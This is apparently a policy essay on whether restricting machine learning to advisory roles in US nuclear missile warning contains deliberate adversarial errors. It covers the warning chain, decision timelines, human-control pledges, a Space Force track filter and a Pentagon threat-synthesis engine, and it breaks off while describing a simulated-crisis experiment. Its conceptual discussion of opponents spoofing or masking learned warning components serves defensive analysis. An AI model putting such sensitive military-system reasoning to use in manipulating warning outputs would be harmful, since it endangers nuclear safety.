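# Whether limiting machine learning to advice contains adversarial attack on nuclear warning

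## How a missile warning reaches a decision, and what containing an error would mean

Nuclear early warning means detecting and assessing missile launches early enough for a government to act before the missiles land. The United States completed its first radar network for detecting ballistic missiles in 1961, added infrared satellites in the 1970s, and still relies on both. These sensors are part of the larger system of nuclear command, control and communications, which also carries the president's orders to the forces. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the requirement for this system as "always/never", meaning that the forces must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order and that no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order.

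Warning carries so much weight because some of the weapons, intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), sit in silos at fixed locations, where an attacker could find and destroy them. According to War on the Rocks, a defence-policy outlet, the United States adopted a posture of launch under attack in 1979, which means firing the silo missiles after an enemy launch but before the enemy's warheads arrive. The president would be acting before any warhead had exploded, solely on sensor data that software and crews had interpreted.

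Several nuclear-armed states have promised that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Many officials and analysts infer that machine learning is acceptable in missile warning as long as it only advises. Whether that holds when an opponent tries to make the advice wrong depends on how the advice reaches the people who decide, and on who has what information at each step.

### From the satellite to the president

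The fullest recent public account of the path a missile warning takes is in *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of US launch authority that draws on interviews with former officials. A ballistic missile's engines produce a large plume of heat during the first minutes of flight. The satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System detect the plume and send the data to ground stations. The stations process the data and forward the result to NORAD, the US-Canadian command in Colorado that warns of attack on North America; to Strategic Command in Omaha, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

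*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 Strategic Command instruction, which the command released with redactions and may since have replaced. The instruction divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection is picking out a launch against a background that includes aurora and solar glare. Discrimination is separating launches that threaten US interests from those that do not, using features such as location and direction. Notification is passing the result to the command centres. Crews work alongside the software at each step, and a U.S. Air Force directive makes one satellite warning squadron responsible for ensuring that the data have been analysed and validated before they are passed on. The crews are well practised, since by Hayes's account an uneventful shift at the satellite control base in Colorado brings about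 six to twenty missiles, and a regional war can bring hundreds in a day. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the balance between catching launches and producing anomalous reports, but the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

If a launch appears to be heading for the United States, the warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command tell their commanders and give a first assessment of how confident they are. Knight-Boyle writes that the president would probably hear of it if confidence is high and other intelligence supports the report, especially if the country is already in a crisis. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, described to Knight-Boyle a series of conferences in which advisers first try to confirm what is happening, more senior people then join, and the president comes in if necessary. In a massive surprise attack, the commander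 in Omaha or the officer in charge at the Pentagon centre would instead bring in the president at once.

Meanwhile, ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom track the missiles as they coast, which lets crews estimate where they came from and where they will land. If the president wants to discuss striking back, the emergency conference becomes a formal decision conference. The president may choose a prepared strike option, ask for a different one or do nothing, and needs nobody's consent. The Pentagon centre can encode and send an order in about a minute, and nobody can recall missiles launched on that order.

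### The minutes available

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) puts a missile's flight time at around 30 minutes from Russian territory and perhaps half that from a submarine close to US shores. War on the Rocks reports that planners allow at least five minutes for the US launch sequence. Subtracting those five minutes from the flight time gives the end of the decision window, which runs from the first warning to the last moment the president can order a response. The table combines these figures with Knight-Boyle's detection timings.

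| Event | ICBM from Russia, minutes after launch | Submarine missile fired near the US coast, minutes after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the plume | First minutes | First minutes |
| Warning teams give a first assessment; the president may get a call | A few minutes | A few minutes |
| Ground radar detects the missile | About 10 | Varies with the launch point |
| Last moment to order the silo missiles out | About 25 | About 10 |
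| Warheads arrive | About 30 | About 15 |

These numbers are rough. Knight-Boyle estimates that silo missiles could fire as soon as two minutes after their crews receive an order, not five, which would make the last moment slightly later. US submarines need longer, twelve minutes according to Brown and Lewis in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* and about fifteen according to Knight-Boyle, but submarines at sea are hard to find, so their missiles don't have to be launched before an attack arrives.

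The president gets only part of the window, and estimates of that part vary widely. Brown and Lewis cite at most twelve minutes, and Knight-Boyle cites less than ten. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, said roughly six in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis subtracts the time officers need to confirm that a real attack is under way, which leaves two or three minutes at best. These estimates are calculated by subtraction, not measured in a real attack, and they seem to depend heavily on how long each author thinks the checking would take.

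All of them also assume that the president wants to fire before the warheads land, but a president could choose to wait. A declassified critique from the Carter administration, published by the National Security Archive (2019), held that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but should not, as a matter of policy, have to decide that quickly.

Russia's position is similar and in one respect tighter. The Soviet Union adopted the same readiness to launch on warning, and according to the National Security Archive Russia kept it after the Cold War. Postol (2024) gives a timeline for a Russian response to an attack with a short flight time, starting with radar rather than satellites. Incoming missiles take a minute to rise above the radar horizon, and the radars take another to track and characterise them. The leadership then has one to three minutes to confer. Sending and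 authenticating the order, working through the launch procedure and getting the missiles clear of their silos bring the total to between seven and thirteen minutes. In 1985 the Soviet Union also deployed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system whose command missiles would broadcast a launch order to surviving forces if normal communications had failed. Little public detail is available on China. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe its system as much simpler than the American or Russian one, with no Cold War hardware to retrofit, so China can adopt newer technology faster.

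### Why two kinds of sensor

US practice is to seek confirmation from two sources that rely on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and ground radar, which the military calls dual phenomenology. The infrared satellites detect heat, so sunlight or a jet engine's afterburner can also produce a strong signal. Radar detects the echo of a radio pulse from a solid object, so an orbiting satellite or a piece of debris can confuse it. Glare that resembles a missile plume returns no radar echo, and a satellite or debris has no burning engine for the infrared sensors to detect. A false attack would appear in both only if two unrelated errors happened at the same time and produced matching details.

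A second satellite does not give the same protection. Hayes notes that under the 2011 instruction, theatre coverage counts as fully capable only if two infrared sensors view the area from different angles. The second view improves the estimate of the missile's location and type. But both satellites detect heat, so something that resembles a missile plume in one satellite's data may well resemble one in the other's.

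The practice has limits unrelated to machine learning. Radar confirmation of an ICBM attack comes about ten minutes into the flight, and Knight-Boyle points out that a president under pressure might decide before it arrives. In a submarine attack, waiting for radar confirmation may leave little time to decide. The Mitchell Institute (2022), a US think tank on air and space power, adds that China and Russia are fielding low-flying hypersonic missiles that US ground radars cannot track in time to provide warning. The second source may therefore be missing in an attack with those weapons.

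The officer is protected by independent evidence, meaning information about a possible attack that the same deception or fault has not altered. Radar and infrared data are independent in this sense when they leave the sensors. But if one program merges them into a single assessment and the officer sees only that assessment, a fault in the program affects everything the officer sees, even though the data came from two sensors.

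### Learned components and deliberate errors

A learned component is software whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data by machine learning instead of writing it as rules. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes two phases. In training, the system adjusts a large set of internal numbers, called parameters, until they capture patterns in example data. In use, it applies those parameters to new inputs. A programmer can in principle follow hand-written rules from input to output and find out why a report appeared. This is generally impossible with an advanced learned component, because people cannot read its parameters as reasons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of thirty specialists, reports that the United States already uses rule-based software to combine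 early-warning data from several command centres, and is probably exploring learned components.

An advisory system informs a human officer but triggers no action by itself. It may or may not contain learned components. It might sort infrared detections into launches and background, or join a series of detections into a track, which the software treats as a single moving object. It might also estimate the probability that an attack is under way.

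Any such system will sometimes be wrong. An adversarial error is a wrong output that an opponent has deliberately caused, and it can go in two directions:

- A spoofed output reports a threat that is not there. The officer's screen shows a group of missiles rising from a silo field, with high confidence, while every missile in the field is still in its silo.
- Masking suppresses or downgrades a report of a real threat. A missile has left a submarine, and the software files the detection as background noise or as a harmless space launch, so that no alert appears.

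Warning crews are familiar with accidental false alarms and missed launches. The 2011 instruction's procedures for theatre warning, which covers shorter-range missiles aimed at forces abroad, define a "false report" as a released report that does not meet the release criteria or describes an event that never took place. A real launch that an operator fails to report counts as a "mission failure". Accidents happen at random with respect to the political situation, but an opponent who causes an error on purpose can choose its timing and content, and would presumably pick a moment when the error looks plausible.

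### The case for keeping machine learning to advice

The strongest argument that an advisory role makes such errors tolerable is that people can still prevent a launch. An opponent who corrupts software that controls a launcher can cause a launch, while one who corrupts software that only advises causes an alarmed crew and a conference call. People in several command centres, with different duties and commanders, stand between that call and any weapon. They know things that no detection software takes into account, such as whether there is a crisis, what the intelligence agencies have reported this week, and whether an attack would make sense for the country supposedly launching it. They can wait for radar data, and the president can decline to respond before impact and leave retaliation to the submarines.

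These people also know that their instruments are fallible. Greg Weaver, a former official on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that one can have very high confidence in a warning but that "there is almost no such thing as absolute certainty". A profession that views its existing sensors this way has reason to view a new algorithm the same way. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, argues that faster analysis could give leaders more time to think and so reduce the risk of close calls like those of the Cold War. On this view, refusing the algorithm's advice for fear of deception would avoid rare errors caused by an attacker but lead to more ordinary mistakes.

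Higgins attaches conditions, though. Decision-makers should never rely solely on AI for information and should always be able to check its conclusions against independent sources, and the warning system should still work if the AI fails. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop were similarly less worried about outputs that people can validate without time pressure than about outputs meant to support a rapid decision. The case therefore assumes that the officer has other evidence, time to look at it and the willingness to let it count against what the screen shows, so it can hold for some advisory functions but not others.

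### The test of containment

In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019), Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD, classifies outcomes by whether the attack is real and whether the president orders an immediate response. No attack and no launch is a close call. Responding to a real attack is what the system exists to make possible. The other two outcomes are disasters: launching against an attack that is not happening, and failing to respond to one that is. Winnefeld allows that a malicious actor might have generated the warning, perhaps through a cyber attack. Spoofed outputs make the first disaster more likely, and masking makes the second more likely.

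Containment is the condition that officers under attack decide no worse with the advisory system than they would without it. "Under attack" refers here to the attack on the system: an opponent is trying to corrupt its output, whether or not any missile is in the air. Let *p* be the chance that officers treat as real an attack that is not happening, and *q* the chance that they fail to recognise a real attack in time to act on it, both in the presence of such an opponent. Containment then requires

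*p*(with the system) ≤ *p*(without it), and *q*(with the system) ≤ *q*(without it).

Containment depends on whether the system makes officers easier to mislead than they would be working from the sensor data alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers reject 95 of every 100 spoofed alerts, but that without the system the same opponent would have misled them only twice in 100 attempts. The system has then raised *p* from 0.02 to 0.05, and containment fails even though the officers reject most spoofed alerts. Containment can still hold when a system sometimes misleads its users, if an opponent could have misled them just as often by attacking the sensors directly.

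"Without it" has to mean with a crew that has the sensor data and training to work unaided. The workshop participants worried that human skills would degrade as people came to rely on machines, and almost any system would pass the test if compared with a crew that had already lost those skills. A system could also fail the test and still be worth having, because the benefit of fewer ordinary false alarms might outweigh the harm an opponent could do by exploiting it. A government may find this argument about net benefit persuasive, but it is different from the claim that an advisory role makes the errors an opponent causes harmless.

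Keeping launch authority in human hands does not by itself satisfy either inequality. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical chain with no people between the sensors and the head of government. Software takes in the sensor readings, interprets them and tells the leader, with great confidence, what to do. The leader makes the decision, but knows nothing about the supposed attack except what the system has supplied, and so has no basis for rejecting a spoofed recommendation. The real US chain is very different because it includes many people, but each of them adds protection only to the extent that they know something the software did not tell them, so five officers looking at the same corrupted display may provide little more protection than one.

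In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, supports human control of launch decisions and welcomes the growing international agreement on it. But Shanahan thinks this agreement overshadows a harder problem, which is that AI may create false confidence in the information leaders rely on. Some of that information will come from intelligence and conventional military systems outside the nuclear chain, and leaders may not know that AI was involved.

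Launch authority offers even less protection against masking. The president can order or withhold a response only after someone raises the question. If a learned component downgrades the satellite report of a submarine launch, that report will not trigger a conference. The first warning may then come from radar, after part of a ten-minute window has passed.

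## What governments have promised, and which advisory systems are being built

A promise of human control can cover the launch order, the decision behind it, or the information the president uses to decide. Software that filters or interprets warning data supplies information, so a promise limited to orders and decisions does not cover it. Official texts differ a good deal in which of these they cover, although people often describe them all as "human in the loop".

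### What the United States has committed to

The broadest American wording is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy. The department promised to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. Assessing a missile warning informs such a decision, so the promise covers the warning system as well as the launch order. The administration repeated the promise in an October 2024 policy memorandum on AI and national security, as Liang reported in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (2024).

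What the promise requires is less clear inside the warning system, where a filter might discard some tracks before any crew member sees them. On a strict reading, discarding a track is critical to informing the president, because the track might have been a missile, so a person would have to take part in every rejection. That would defeat the purpose of a filter that handles thousands of tracks. On a looser reading, officers need only examine the tracks the filter lets through. The Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, writes in *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) that in past practice "human in the loop" meant that people verified and analysed the information the command systems gave them, dealt with technical problems and made the launch decisions. This gives some support to the looser reading, because people can only verify information they receive.

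In the posture review, the department also expressed high confidence that its redundant sensors would detect and characterise an attack, and said that the president would have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. It added that the United States does not rely on launching under attack to make its deterrent credible. If the department is right, officers will usually have a chance to catch a bad output. But an opponent who deliberately causes errors is not limited to the most plausible scenarios, and would have some reason to choose one that leaves little time.

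A posture review sets out one administration's policy, but Congress put a narrower commitment into law in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The section opens with a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that creates no duties. In it, Congress welcomed the "considered use" of machine learning to strengthen the security of early warning networks, and urged particular care that it not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

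The section then states that US policy is that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Congress listed the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". All three items concern weapons or the orders sent to them, whereas warning data travels from the sensors to the president. The word "informing", which broadened the scope of the posture review, does not appear. A learned component that misreads a satellite detection would therefore breach the policy only if one interpreted "nuclear safeguards" loosely enough to include the warning itself.

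At least some of the people behind the law seem to have wanted this. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, wrote in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning while preserving human judgement over the use of nuclear weapons. Adversarial attack puts very nearly this inference in question, that human judgement is preserved when AI is used in warning. Encode's account also goes a little further than the text, because strengthening the *security* of a warning network could just mean defending it against hackers rather than interpreting sensor data. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, give cybersecurity as their example of continuing Pentagon work on AI in nuclear command.

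Congress passed another defence act a year later, and President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* describes its provisions on missile numbers, a new sea-launched cruise missile and faster weapons development, but lists none on AI in nuclear command. Because the overview is selective, this is only weak evidence that the act doesn't address the subject.

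### What other governments have agreed to

The best-known international commitment is also one of the narrowest. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that both presidents saw a need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a real diplomatic step. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. But the commitment covers only the decision, so a country could keep it with only software between the sensors and the head of government, as long as the leader decided.

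France and the United Kingdom use a formula close to that of the American posture review, promising human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The UN General Assembly quotes those words in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December. The Assembly went further than any of the nuclear-armed states by demanding human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems themselves, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies to that effect and to affirm that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use autonomously.

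The resolution's preamble comes closest of these texts to addressing adversarial error. Members expressed concern about "malfunction, exploitation or intrusion", automation bias, shortened response times, and misleading outputs that could lead to accidental or unintended nuclear use.

The Assembly did not define nuclear command, control and communications, so it is unclear whether its demand covers warning software. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, while in China the term refers primarily to the software and applications of command-and-control systems. A learned filter on satellite data would therefore fall under the resolution in American usage but perhaps not in Chinese usage. Even where the resolution applies, a supervisor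 could exercise a kind of oversight by monitoring the filter's overall performance without ever looking at a rejected track.

General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and no nuclear-armed state voted for this one. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea voted no. China must have abstained, since *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the text or abstained.

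France and the United Kingdom opposed a resolution that quoted their own pledge, so these votes do not show a rejection of human control. The American delegation had attacked a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards a "global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A similar dislike of outside regulation may explain the American vote on this one.

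Supporters of a broader rule tried again at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which met in April and May. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* describes new wording in the 13 May draft on the risks of emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence". Sethi and Samudra (2026) write in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* that proposals that humans must retain control over nuclear command, control and communications had unusually broad support. Russia called the reference unnecessary, and it disappeared from the text. The conference closed without a consensus document, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*.

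Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use as a bargaining chip. That conclusion seems too strong for most of these states, because the two writers describe an objection only from Russia. The conference added nothing to the existing commitments.

None of these texts forbids a learned component in missile warning, and none specifies what an officer must be able to see. Su and colleagues find broad agreement that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but no clear definition of which actions this covers. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, Isabelle Williams argues that it is unclear what meaningful control would consist of if decision-makers rely on AI-generated assessments. Williams wants governments to carry out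 independent reviews of where AI is entering nuclear systems and their supporting systems, which would at least establish what the promises apply to.

### A filter for false missile tracks

The US Space Force has been developing a learned component for the part of the warning path that the narrower promises do not cover. The project, called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, won a 2022 competition among the staff of Space Systems Command, which acquires the Space Force's equipment (Sodders 2023, *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*). Anita McCorvey, who ran support for the infrared warning satellites, and McCorvey's team received $3 million towards a total budget of $5.4 million.

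The team wanted to reduce the number of false events that operators have to look at. By its figures, Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events each month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The team expected new satellites and new conflicts to increase the number of tracks. Some kind of filter is unavoidable at these volumes, and the existing software already applies its own tests before reporting anything.

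The learned filter analyses dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, and classifies the event as real or false in real time. A rocket under power climbs and accelerates in a way that a patch of reflected sunlight does not, so combining such features can resolve many cases that a single measurement would leave unclear. The developers used logs from past operations to inform the algorithms. In a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the filter removed 80% of the false ones and, Sodders reports, discarded no real events.

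This is a good result for ordinary errors but much less informative about errors an opponent causes deliberately, since Sodders mentions no test in which an opponent tried to make a real launch resemble a false track. How reassuring the result is also depends on how many of the 100,000 tracks were real, which Sodders does not report.

The published figures are hard to reconcile. If 6,500 events a month included 1,200 false alarms for each real one, only five or six of them would be real. But Hayes's study of warning procedures gives a figure of about six to twenty missiles for a single uneventful shift. The two numbers in the Space Force account probably come from different stages of processing, with the 1,200 false alarms counted before some initial screening and the 6,500 events after it. They give a fair idea of the scale of the problem, but it would be unwise to multiply them together.

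Space Systems Command planned to accept the filter for operations by the end of March 2025, the second quarter of fiscal year 2025. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, adds that Northrop Grumman developed the algorithms for the Space-Based Infrared System's satellites in geosynchronous orbit, and also says operational use was planned to start in 2025. Neither account shows that the filter entered service, and software projects of this sort often run late, so its present status is uncertain.

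It is also uncertain whether officers can see the tracks that the filter rejects. The software could delete them, log them for engineers to study later, or move them to a second list that an operator can open during a shift. Sodders writes of reducing the false events "presented to operators", which fits all three designs. The developers intended to add the filter without disrupting the existing processing algorithms, so the unfiltered output may well survive somewhere in the system, though it would be of little use to a crew that could not display it.

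How advisory the filter is depends largely on whether the crew can open the list of rejected tracks. A crew that can open it may overrule the software, but otherwise the software has in effect made the decision on each rejected track, although it launches nothing and gives no orders. McCorvey described the aim as minimising what the operator has to "read, evaluate and understand", so that only the final decision remains. A person still makes that decision, but with less material than before, and the software has selected that material.

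Space Systems Command has been introducing a newer ground system, Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution, or FORGE. It consists of a software framework, a set of processing applications, a command-and-control part and relay ground stations. Space Systems Command announced that the 11th Space Warning Squadron, at Buckley in Colorado, had received the new applications for processing infrared data, and said they extended tracking and detected threats faster.

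The announcement mentions neither machine learning nor False Track Reduction, and engineers can achieve improvements like these with conventional software, so FORGE is not evidence that missile warning already uses a learned component. However, FORGE has an open architecture to which many suppliers can add applications, so one of them could later add a learned filter without anyone having to build a new warning system.

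### The call for a threat synthesis engine

A more ambitious project is at a much earlier stage. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in technology from commercial firms, was inviting proposals for a system that would combine scattered sensor data into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* call does not mention nuclear warning. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) places the system in missile defence, where operators have to decide within minutes how to use a limited stock of interceptors. Because DIU is requesting prototypes, the call shows only that the Pentagon wants such a system.

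DIU wants software that takes in live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. The software should classify events, attribute them to particular actors or weapons, and distinguish objects that are close together, which existing tools do poorly. It should attach confidence scores to its outputs, show its reasoning and record where the data came from. The record of sources could help an officer a good deal, because an officer who can trace an alert to a particular radar can check that radar.

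Data must be available on a display within five seconds of arriving, and DIU would prefer two. When officers have minutes to decide, this speed would save time that they could spend on checking. It also means that no analyst can review the combined picture before it appears, so all human checking has to come afterwards.

The security requirements cover access controls, the protection of classified data and known software vulnerabilities. DIU asks for reliable notifications in "degraded data environments", but the call does not explicitly require vendors to test the system against an opponent who manipulates what the sensors pick up. Even if a system met every listed security standard and no intruder entered its network, it could still produce a false result because an opponent had manipulated what its sensors picked up. The government might add such tests later in the procurement.

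DIU also asks for output in two forms, a visual display for human operators and a direct machine-to-machine feed to "drive" automated command-and-control workflows. It wants the alerts to work with an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop, or no human involvement. In common usage, a person in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches and can step in to stop it.

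The project matters for nuclear warning, though that is not its stated purpose. Shanahan worried that leaders in a nuclear crisis will draw on conventional military systems without knowing that AI shaped the information. A system that identifies missiles and attributes them to a country would be an obvious source to consult. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's overall design for conventional command networks includes integration with nuclear command, where "appropriate", as a main line of effort. Any link between the synthesis engine and nuclear warning is still speculation.

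### Five things an advisory system can do

"Advisory" covers software that does different jobs. Su and colleagues group the uses of AI in nuclear command by mission (strategic warning, targeting and decision support). Grouping them by how they affect the information an officer receives is more useful for judging the effect of a wrong output.

| Function | What the software does | What the officer receives |
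|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes detections or tracks that it scores as false | A shorter set of reports |
| Ranking | Orders reports by likelihood or urgency | Every report, with some placed first |
| Classifying | Assigns an object to a type, such as missile, space launch or debris | A label, often with a confidence score |
| Fusing | Merges several sources into one picture | A combined assessment |
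| Recommending | Proposes one response or several | Options to accept, change or refuse |

False Track Reduction classifies each track as real or false and then filters on the result. The synthesis engine would mainly classify and fuse data, and its confidence scores would make ranking easy to add. The nearest real example of a system that recommends actions is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a planned network for conventional forces. According to the Arms Control Association, the network's software helps commanders digest battlefield data and then gives them a menu of possible responses. Recommending a nuclear response would be a much bigger step, and neither False Track Reduction nor the synthesis engine is designed to do that.

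Engineers building a track filter also have logs of huge numbers of false alarms and a fair number of real launches, because countries test missiles regularly and fire them in regional wars. Nobody has comparable records of nuclear attacks. The Arms Control Association warns that developers would have to train software to recognise such an attack using simulations, and that it might learn patterns which exist only in those simulations. The association considers reliance on algorithms premature even for pattern analysis in early warning. That objection applies more strongly to software that judges whether a nuclear war is beginning than to software that judges whether a bright spot is moving like a rocket.

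The boundaries between the functions are less firm than the table suggests, because they depend partly on the display. If a program ranks 200 tracks but the screen has room for only 20 and the officer rarely scrolls down, the program is in effect filtering out 180 tracks. A classifier also acts as a filter if somebody sets the display to hide everything labelled as debris. A fused assessment that reads "attack under way, high confidence" comes close to a recommendation when the crew's procedures prescribe what to do after such an assessment. An error induced by an opponent would therefore do different damage depending on the display and the procedures, even with identical code.

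### The same software in a different role

Whether a system is "advisory" depends on how people use its output, which they can change without changing the program. Suppose the synthesis engine scores an object as a ballistic missile with 93% confidence. In one installation, the score appears on an analyst's screen, and nothing happens until the analyst acts. In a second, the score goes to a system that prepares an interceptor and proceeds unless an operator objects within some number of seconds. In a third, the score goes straight to the interceptor system with no person involved. Only the first installation is advisory, although all three use the same model with the same parameters. DIU has asked for alerts that can serve all three.

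Designers have good reasons to want this flexibility. A commander defending a base against dozens of incoming missiles may have no time to approve each interception, and a mistaken interception is usually far less serious than a mistaken nuclear launch. Separate programs for every level of automation would also cost more and might produce conflicting results. But with this flexibility, a government cannot settle whether a system is advisory just by checking it at purchase. It would have to check the connections, settings and procedures wherever people use the system, and check again whenever they changed.

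The Arms Control Association proposes that nuclear-armed states keep their early warning systems separate from the systems that authorise nuclear use, and require a person to carry information from one to the other. This would prevent the most dangerous change in a warning system's role, in which its output begins to trigger launch procedures directly. The separation would also be easier to inspect than a general promise of human control, because an engineer can check whether a connection exists.

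The barrier would not affect how people use the software on the warning side. Even with a person at the barrier, a squadron could turn a ranked list into a filtered one, or a headquarters could begin to treat a fused assessment as sufficient grounds for calling a conference. The person at the barrier would then pass on a report that other people and programs had already shaped, perhaps unable to tell which tracks had dropped out before it arrived.

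## How far a false alert from an advisory system moves human judgement

An officer who cannot see how software has shaped a warning has to judge it partly by the system's record, and a good record makes a spoofed output more convincing. The officer may then act on wrong advice, which is called a commission error. One possible cause is automation bias, which means relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. But an officer can also make the error by reasoning soundly from a reliability figure that was accurate in peacetime but became wrong when an opponent interfered.

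### How much an alert should count

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the amount by which an alert should change an officer's mind. Let *h* be the chance that the system raises an alert during a shift if an attack is under way, and *f* the chance that it raises one if there is no attack. Then

odds of attack after the alert = odds before the alert × *h*/*f*.

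Suppose the probability of an alert during a shift is 0.99 if there is an attack (*h*) and 0.001 if there is not (*f*). With three shifts a day, this means about one false alert a year. An alert multiplies the odds of attack by 990. If the odds were 1 to 100,000 before the alert, they are about 1 to 100 after it. The officer should still think the alert is almost certainly false.

Now suppose an opponent causes a false alert with probability *s* during a shift with no attack. False alerts can then be accidental or deliberate, so the factor falls to about *h*/(*f* + *s*). If *s* is 0.01, the factor is 0.99/0.011, or 90. An officer who learned the system's reliability in peacetime cannot know this and still multiplies by 990. The table shows the effect on the officer's estimate, again with invented numbers.

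| Odds of attack before the alert | Officer's estimate, using 990 | Correct estimate if *s* = 0.01 | Correct estimate if *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100,000 (quiet period) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 to 1,000 (crisis) | 50% | 8% | 1% |
| 1 to 100 (severe crisis) | 91% | 47% | 9% |

In a quiet period the mistake hardly matters, because the officer rightly thinks an attack is very unlikely with or without it. In a crisis it makes an alert that is probably false seem as likely to be real as false. The column for *s* = 0.1 may be the most realistic for a crisis, since an opponent who can cause a false alert has little reason to do so in a quiet period.

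Officers cannot estimate *s* from the system's logs, because an opponent who has found a way to cause false alerts and is saving it for later leaves no trace in them. Tests in which nobody plays the opponent miss this too. The value of *h* is also hard to estimate, because nobody has observed a large nuclear attack, but it matters much less. Lowering *h* from 0.99 to 0.9 only reduces the peacetime factor from 990 to 900.

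Lowering the ordinary false alarm rate, *f*, widens the gap between what officers believe and what is true. The officer's factor is 1 + *s*/*f* times the true one, or 11 times in the first example. If engineers cut *f* tenfold, to 0.0001, the peacetime factor that the officer relies on rises to 9,900. The true factor with the opponent present rises only from 90 to 98, so the officer's factor is then about 101 times the true one. Fewer false alarms still help when no opponent interferes. But once *f* is far below *s*, the value of an alert depends almost entirely on how often the opponent succeeds.

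The example assumes that people learn a machine's reliability from experience, and experiments broadly support this. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes a typical design, in which participants sort items from a production line with an automated aid and find out after each decision whether they and the aid were right. People trust accurate aids more than inaccurate ones. Less sensibly, they also tend to carry trust they have learned with one AI system over to another, a habit that Duan and colleagues identified and Romeo and Conti (2025) highlighted in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies. So a crew might trust a new learned component because the software before it had been reliable.

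### A false warning in a simulated crisis

The experiment most like a real nuclear warning was part of an undergraduate thesis. It put people in a position like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a satellite report of incoming American missiles to be false. The 113 participants worked through five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. In each one they saw 25 early-warning indicators, such as a sudden near-silence in North Korean communications. They had 105 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

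Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model with military training data, but the researcher had controlled its contents. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. For one group, the AI assessment roughly matched events all four times. For the other, it failed once, giving an unreasonably high estimate in a low-risk crisis. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI assessment put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a strike.

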